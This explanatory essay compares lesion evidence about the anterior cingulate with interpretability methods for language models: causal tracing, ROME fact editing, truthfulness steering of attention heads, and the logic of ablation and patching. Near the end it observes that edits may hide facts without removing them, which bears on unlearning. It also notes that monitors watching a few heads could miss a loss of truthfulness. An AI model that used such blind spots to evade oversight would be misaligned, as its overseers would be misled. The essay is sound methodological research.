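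In 2005, Fellows and Farah tested four patients with damage to the cingulate. The patients were slower than healthy people at the Stroop task overall, but conflict did not impair them any more than it impaired healthy people. *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts* reports that they also adjusted normally when the researchers varied the conflict, both in the Stroop task and in a go/no-go task, where people respond to some cues and not to others. A region can therefore be active during a process without being necessary for it. The cingulate might receive signals about a conflict that other regions resolve, or do something else that difficult trials also require.

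However, a study of four patients is too small to show that the region contributes nothing. If the damage worsened performance by one standard deviation, which is a large effect, a conventional test comparing four patients with twelve healthy people would miss it almost two-thirds of the time.

Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger study, *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, of 176 patients with damage in different parts of the brain. They used NeuroQuery to outline the part of the cingulate that imaging studies associate with the Stroop task. Damage there did not predict poor Stroop scores, but damage to the left lateral frontal cortex did. Adding the cingulate to a statistical model that already included the lateral areas made its expected predictions worse. The same patients' ability to list words beginning with S did depend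 on the cingulate region, so the study included enough damage there to detect an effect.

This is good evidence that people can do the Stroop task without the cingulate, but weaker evidence that they can adjust from one trial to the next without it. Cipolotti and colleagues argue that a fault in either detecting conflict or adjusting to it would lower the overall score. But if every word in a test conflicts with its colour, the amount of conflict never changes, so there is little to adjust to.

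Studies disagree about whether damage to the cingulate stops people from adjusting after conflict. *The Regulation of Cognitive Control following Rostral Anterior Cingulate Cortex Lesion in Humans* (2007) found that patients with damage towards the front of the cingulate did not adjust. In 2012, Sheth and colleagues reported that surgery on the cingulate abolished adjustment. But van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues tested people before and after a dummy treatment, and argued in *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions* (2015) that practice could explain the loss.

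Boschin and colleagues found normal adjustment in three patients with cingulate damage and impaired adjustment in three with lateral damage. This contrast is less clear because they used a more lenient, one-tailed test for the lateral group. With a two-tailed test, neither group differs significantly from healthy people (p = 0.07 for the lateral group and 0.20 for the cingulate group). The patients' injuries were also 11 years old on average, so other tissue may have taken over the damaged areas' function.

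The cingulate may still be necessary for a narrower function. In *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) asked five patients and 19 healthy people to report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it.

| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time when the other arrows conflicted | 108 ms | 26 ms |
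| Slowing on the trial after an error | 54 ms | 24 ms |
| Share of errors corrected | 66% | 68% |
| Time taken to correct an error | 709 ms | 223 ms |

The patients corrected as many errors as healthy people but took about three times as long. Modirrousta and Fellows suggested that the damage kept them from sensing an error as they made it. If so, they should also be overconfident in wrong answers, and a second experiment with a memory task supported this. When healthy people wrongly said a letter matched an earlier one, they were only "somewhat certain" 70% of the time, compared with 14% for the patients. But only four healthy people and three patients made enough errors to include, and two of the five patients had damage well beyond the cingulate. The first row of the table also complicates the earlier findings, since conflict slowed three of the five patients unusually strongly.

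Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026), in *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 68 stroke patients while they played a guessing game. A signal that normally follows feedback averaged 0.05 microvolts in the six patients with damage to the rear part of the right cingulate and 0.81 in the other 62. The cingulate therefore seems to be needed to produce this signal, but the study did not test whether patients who lack the signal learn less from feedback.

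### How causal tracing locates a fact

In a language model, researchers can interfere with any part they like and then undo the change. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe how it works and give an example:

1. The researcher runs the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" through the model and saves its internal activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
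2. The researcher runs the prompt again but adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run, but at one token and one layer replaces the activations with those saved from the first run. The later layers then continue as usual.
4. The researcher measures how much of the lost probability returns:

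recovery = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If the probability of "Seattle" rose to 0.462, the recovery would be 0.461/0.922, or 50%. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the activations contain enough information to restore the answer.

Meng and colleagues found that average recovery was greatest in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Needle"). They concluded that the MLPs in these layers, which process each token's activations separately, help the model recall the fact. They also designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

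These maps are less precise than they look, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored five, so their result for layer 6 covers layers 4 to 8. This blurs the map much as smoothing blurs a brain scan.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best where recovery is greatest. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers, and measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

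Tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts with greater recovery there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers researchers usually edit, but edits to the usual layers still changed those facts.

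One weakness of this test is that almost every edit succeeded. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. It helped most when the editing task imitated tracing itself, by making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt.

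They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 points to the model's score for "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 8 points to its score for "Rome". The model will answer "Rome", even though the edit didn't change layers 16 to 20.

The 2022 tracing results may still be correct. Tracing can show where a model's activations contain information about a fact, and Hase and colleagues think researchers have learned something from it about how models recall facts. But a successful edit at layer 6 is not evidence that the model stored the fact there. The experiments tested only short English statements on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which are now old and small, so tracing may be more useful in other cases.

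The explanation also matters for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge such as private data or instructions for making a weapon from a model. If an edit can override a fact without removing it, the model's failure to give the fact afterwards is weak evidence that the fact is gone. The model might still produce it when asked in different words, or after further training weakens the edit.

### Is truthfulness located in 16 attention heads?

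Researchers have made similar claims about behaviour that matters for safety, such as telling the truth or refusing harmful requests. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that changing the activations of a few attention heads made a model more truthful, and that changing every head worked no better. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and then tested whether the chosen heads were special.

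They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the head's activations, then picked the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. They calculated the average difference between each selected head's activations for true and false answers, and added it to that head's activations while the model wrote new answers.

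The model's score was its truthfulness multiplied by its informativeness, because a model can avoid saying anything false by saying nothing useful. The 16 chosen heads scored much better than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many researchers would have accepted this as good evidence that truthfulness is localized in those heads.

Wang and Veitch suspected the comparison was unfair because the same data determined both the choice of heads and the edits. If a classifier can barely separate true from false answers at a head, the average difference there may be mostly noise. An edit based on that difference could fail even if a better edit to the same head would work.

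They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as training with no restriction on which heads to change. But editing random sets often worked just as well, including sets that had shown almost no effect with the simpler edits.

They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the unrestricted training, and the classifier had not been especially accurate at any of those five. If the same share holds across the model, about 210 of its 1,024 heads would work individually (95% interval roughly 95 to 415). A random set of 16 would then have a 98% chance of including at least one, which may be why random sets did so well.

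Successful editing is therefore very weak evidence of a unique location. Even if truthfulness were located in one head and editing that head always worked, finding a head where an edit works would raise the probability that it is the right one from 1 in 1,024 to only about 1 in 210.

Defenders of the original claim could reply that trained edits are too powerful to be a fair test. Training can make a head send a signal it never sent before, so success at a random head may show only that later layers respond to whatever the head sends them. The simpler edit uses a difference that already exists in the model's activations, so it is a better test of what the model was doing before the edit. This reply reasonably supports the idea that the 16 heads contain unusually clear information about truth. But anyone who makes it can no longer argue that truthfulness must be located in those heads because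 editing them works.

Wang and Veitch found a small difference that supports this defence. When the model selected from fixed answers instead of writing its own, edits to the chosen heads worked slightly better than edits to random heads, even when the edits were trained. The chosen heads may have more to do with the information the model holds than with the text it produces, although they caution that this is not rigorous evidence either.

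The result also makes it harder to monitor a model by watching a few of its parts. Someone who watched only the 16 chosen heads could miss a change elsewhere that made the model less truthful.

Wang and Veitch list refusal among the behaviours that researchers try to localize in this way, but they tested only truthfulness, so refusal might still depend on a more distinctive part of a model. Their scores also can't show whether the model's general ability depends on the chosen heads, because informativeness measures whether the answers are still useful, not whether the edit has harmed the model's mathematics or grammar.

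### What ablation, patching and steering establish

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience to separate conclusions that researchers tend to conflate. A part of a network may contain information that the network never uses. If changing the part alters the network's behaviour, the part matters causally, but researchers may still not know what operation it performs.

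Hu and colleagues discuss ablation, patching and steering together. Patching replaces activations with those from another run, as in causal tracing, and steering adds a direction to push the model towards some behaviour, as Li and colleagues did. These three ways of interfering with a network support different conclusions, and none of them reveals a part's role by itself.

| Method | Is the information present? | Does the model use it? | Does the part matter causally? |
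|---|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier | Yes, if it succeeds on new data | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ablation | Not shown | Only if it removes that information and nothing else | Yes, if the behaviour changes |
| Patching | Yes, if the two runs differ only in that information and the output changes to match | Yes, under the same conditions | Yes, if the behaviour changes |
| Steering | Not shown | Not shown | Only in the sense that changing the part can change the behaviour |

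Ablation and patching can seem to contradict each other. Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, both contain a fact, and the model needs only one of them to answer correctly. Ablating A changes nothing, because B still supplies the fact. In causal tracing, the noise disables both parts, and restoring A alone restores the correct answer. If the model instead needs both parts, ablating A makes it answer incorrectly, but restoring A alone has no effect. A researcher who used only one method would miss A's role in one of these cases.

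Ablation can also miss a part that matters because other components compensate for its loss. Or it can make a part seem necessary when it isn't, as Hu and colleagues show with an experiment on zebra finches. When researchers temporarily silenced one region of the birds' brains, their singing broke down at once, but birds recovered their song after the region was permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that could work without the region once they had adjusted. Setting a unit to zero might likewise harm a model by giving later layers activations they never normally receive. Replacing the unit's activation with its average, or with its value from a similar input, reduces this risk.

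Researchers can sometimes learn how parts depend on one another by disabling them in different combinations. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, matching areas in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the course it would have taken, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side could therefore preserve the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

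Hu and colleagues turn these lessons into five principles. Researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis that could be wrong. They should distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and distinguish a part's causal effect from its role. They should then work out how the parts depend on one another, and check which parts of the explanation still hold in other conditions and other networks. All five principles rest on the warning that any result depends partly on how researchers measured it. In causal tracing, for example, the kind of noise and the number of restored layers can affect the map. The principles set no standard for how much evidence each step requires, so researchers could follow all of them and still disagree about whether they had found a mechanism.

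Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a part's role by stating what operation it performs and predicting what else should follow. Modirrousta and Fellows did something similar when they moved from slow corrections to a test of overconfidence. A researcher who thinks an attention head helps a model reject common misconceptions could predict that ablating the head will make the model repeat them but won't change its answers to ordinary factual questions. If both kinds of answer get worse, the head matters, but the researcher is wrong about what it does.
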